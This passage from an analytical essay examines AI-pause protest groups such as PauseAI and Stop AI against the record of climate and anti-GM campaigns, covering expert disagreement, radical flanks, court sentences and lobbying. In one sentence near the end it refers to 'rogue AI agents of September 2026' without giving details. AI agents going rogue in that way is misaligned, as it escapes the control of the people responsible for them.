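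### Do the experts agree?

School strikers could simply tell governments to listen to the scientists. AI campaigners can also quote distinguished researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 20%. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

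AI experts are still much further from agreement than climate scientists. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what it would look like. Even those who accept the danger may oppose a pause, because they fear that a less careful company or country would develop advanced AI first. Telling people to listen to the experts therefore doesn't support PauseAI's demand in the way that it supported the demand to cut emissions.

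The lack of consensus may matter less for persuasion than one would expect. In the American experiment on drilling, a scientist's support for a protest hardly made it more convincing. Kaufmyn's jury convicted her after hearing from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. The Kingsnorth jury acquitted after hearing expert evidence, but two juries in different countries are too few to show whether such evidence makes a difference.

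### Can people name the demand?

Just Stop Oil became famous without most people learning what it wanted. PauseAI has an advantage here, since anyone who knows its name can guess roughly what it wants.

PauseAI's name does not specify what should be paused. The group wants to stop the training of more powerful systems but does not object to most existing ones. Transformer, a publication specialising in AI, amended its guide in November 2025 to clarify that not all the groups it listed oppose every form of AI. Just Stop Oil's name caused a similar misunderstanding.

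The wider movement has no common demand. PauseAI wants a temporary halt, Stop AI wants a permanent ban, Irreplaceable wants a freeze until the public and Congress have set rules, and Pull the Plug wants more democratic control. At the San Francisco walkout, some signs were about data centres' water use. Rogers says the climate movement could include many different groups because they shared the overall goal of slowing and reversing global warming. She isn't sure that people worried about extinction, copyright, jobs and privacy could ever agree on one goal.

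It is also unclear who could grant a pause. A British minister could refuse new North Sea licences, but can't stop a company from training a model in the United States. Campaigners could ask a single authority for something within its power, such as refusing planning permission for one data centre, but that wouldn't pause AI.

### Can outsiders tell the groups apart?

In the Austrian experiment, a moderate climate group gained from a radical one only when it publicly distanced itself from the radical group. PauseAI has done this consistently. After the lockdown at OpenAI, PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded".

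Even so, PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse. Their names are similar and their histories overlap, and in 2024 PauseAI co-organised a protest with the man whom Stop AI later reported to the police. Goldman (2026) recounts in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups faced questions after the attack on Altman's home.

In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said the suspect had joined its public server on the chat service Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. The technology investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, nevertheless called the suspect a "PauseAI member" and blamed the movement's predictions of extinction for the attack.

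Opponents of climate action lumped Just Stop Oil together with the Labour party, and PauseAI could similarly be confused with Stop AI. The experiments that found a positive radical flank effect kept the groups distinct, so their results may not apply to PauseAI. Professional organisations such as ControlAI look more likely to gain from a radical flank, because they have a different style and no protesters who could be mistaken for Stop AI's. Researchers could test this by showing people a report on a Stop AI blockade, with or without a statement condemning it, and measuring support for PauseAI and ControlAI.

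PauseAI may be the radical flank of groups that want only safety tests or transparency rules. It obeys the law, so any help it gives them would have to come from its demand for a pause. In the American experiments, radical tactics helped moderates but radical demands did not. However, ideas such as a carbon tax spread after Bill McKibben's attack on the fossil fuel industry, which suggests that radical demands can sometimes help.

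### Does the target fit the complaint?

AI protesters do best on this condition. They have mostly protested at the offices of the companies they accuse, such as OpenAI, so the link between the target and the grievance is obvious. The public tends to accept this kind of target in climate protest.

Protests at sensible targets may attract little attention. Just Stop Oil got much less public attention for blocking oil terminals than for throwing soup. Stop AI's door blockades are less well known than an incident in November 2025, when an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Altman and handed him a summons to testify at the group's trial. The incident made national headlines.

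Blocking an AI company's office also puts very little direct pressure on the company, because staff can work elsewhere and the computers that train its models are in distant data centres. Such protests therefore have to work through publicity.

Stop AI has begun to protest at San Francisco's City Hall instead. Kaufmyn said legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". The Dutch motorway blockades also pressured legislators, but San Francisco's supervisors can't impose an international ban on AGI.

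### How would governments respond?

So far, courts have punished AI protesters more lightly than the M25 protesters. Besides her week in jail, Kaufmyn has to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she can work off with 128 hours of community service. The judge also let the jury hear expert evidence about AI, while English courts now exclude much of the evidence about climate change that activists once relied on.

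The leniency may not last if the protests grow. Britain's harshest sentences followed years of blocked roads, and the laws it passed during those years apply to every cause. Anyone who blocked a motorway over AI would face the same ten-year maximum sentence as Hallam, and police can now restrict a march in Whitehall because of the combined effect of other protests there. The Metropolitan Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon at the London march on 5 December, but that was a lawful procession of a few hundred people.

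American prosecutors may also become less patient after the attack on Altman's home. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said Kaufmyn's conviction rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", a severe description of padlocking a closed office. AI companies can afford good lawyers and could also sue, as the owner of the Dakota Access pipeline did when it won a huge award against Greenpeace.

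AI activists can't rely on punishment to win them public support. Reading about a prison sentence didn't make Germans more generous to Last Generation, and about 20 people came when Kaufmyn announced her own sentence outside City Hall.

### The precedent of genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops got much closer to a pause than any climate group has. From 1999, the European Union approved no new GM crops for several years. In 2018, EU farmers grew GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

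Small groups opposed to GM food got into the news without enormous marches, using stunts such as dressing as superheroes to occupy the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and several countries banned crops that the EU had approved.

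Luck helped the campaign against GM crops. Public opinion turned just after the mad cow disease crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which had anything to do with the crops' safety. The rogue AI agents of September 2026 gave PauseAI UK a similar opportunity, and they were more closely related to its argument.

Other parts of the GM campaign will be harder to repeat. GM food offered shoppers almost nothing they would miss, whereas many people use AI every day. A pause on training new models would leave them the tools they have, but campaigners would need to explain that. At the time of the GM campaign, Green parties that opposed GM crops were in several European governments. ControlAI's signatories in Parliament have acknowledged that AI could cause extinction, but that doesn't commit them to a pause. The AI industry is also better prepared. American biotech companies spent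 over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, while Leading the Future had more than $100 million before its first election.

Europe's political structure gave campaigners against GM crops their biggest advantage. They could win one country at a time, because each government could ban a crop from its own fields and a handful of governments together could block approvals for the whole EU. But a European country that banned the training of advanced AI would stop it only within its own borders, and the companies PauseAI most wants to stop are in California.
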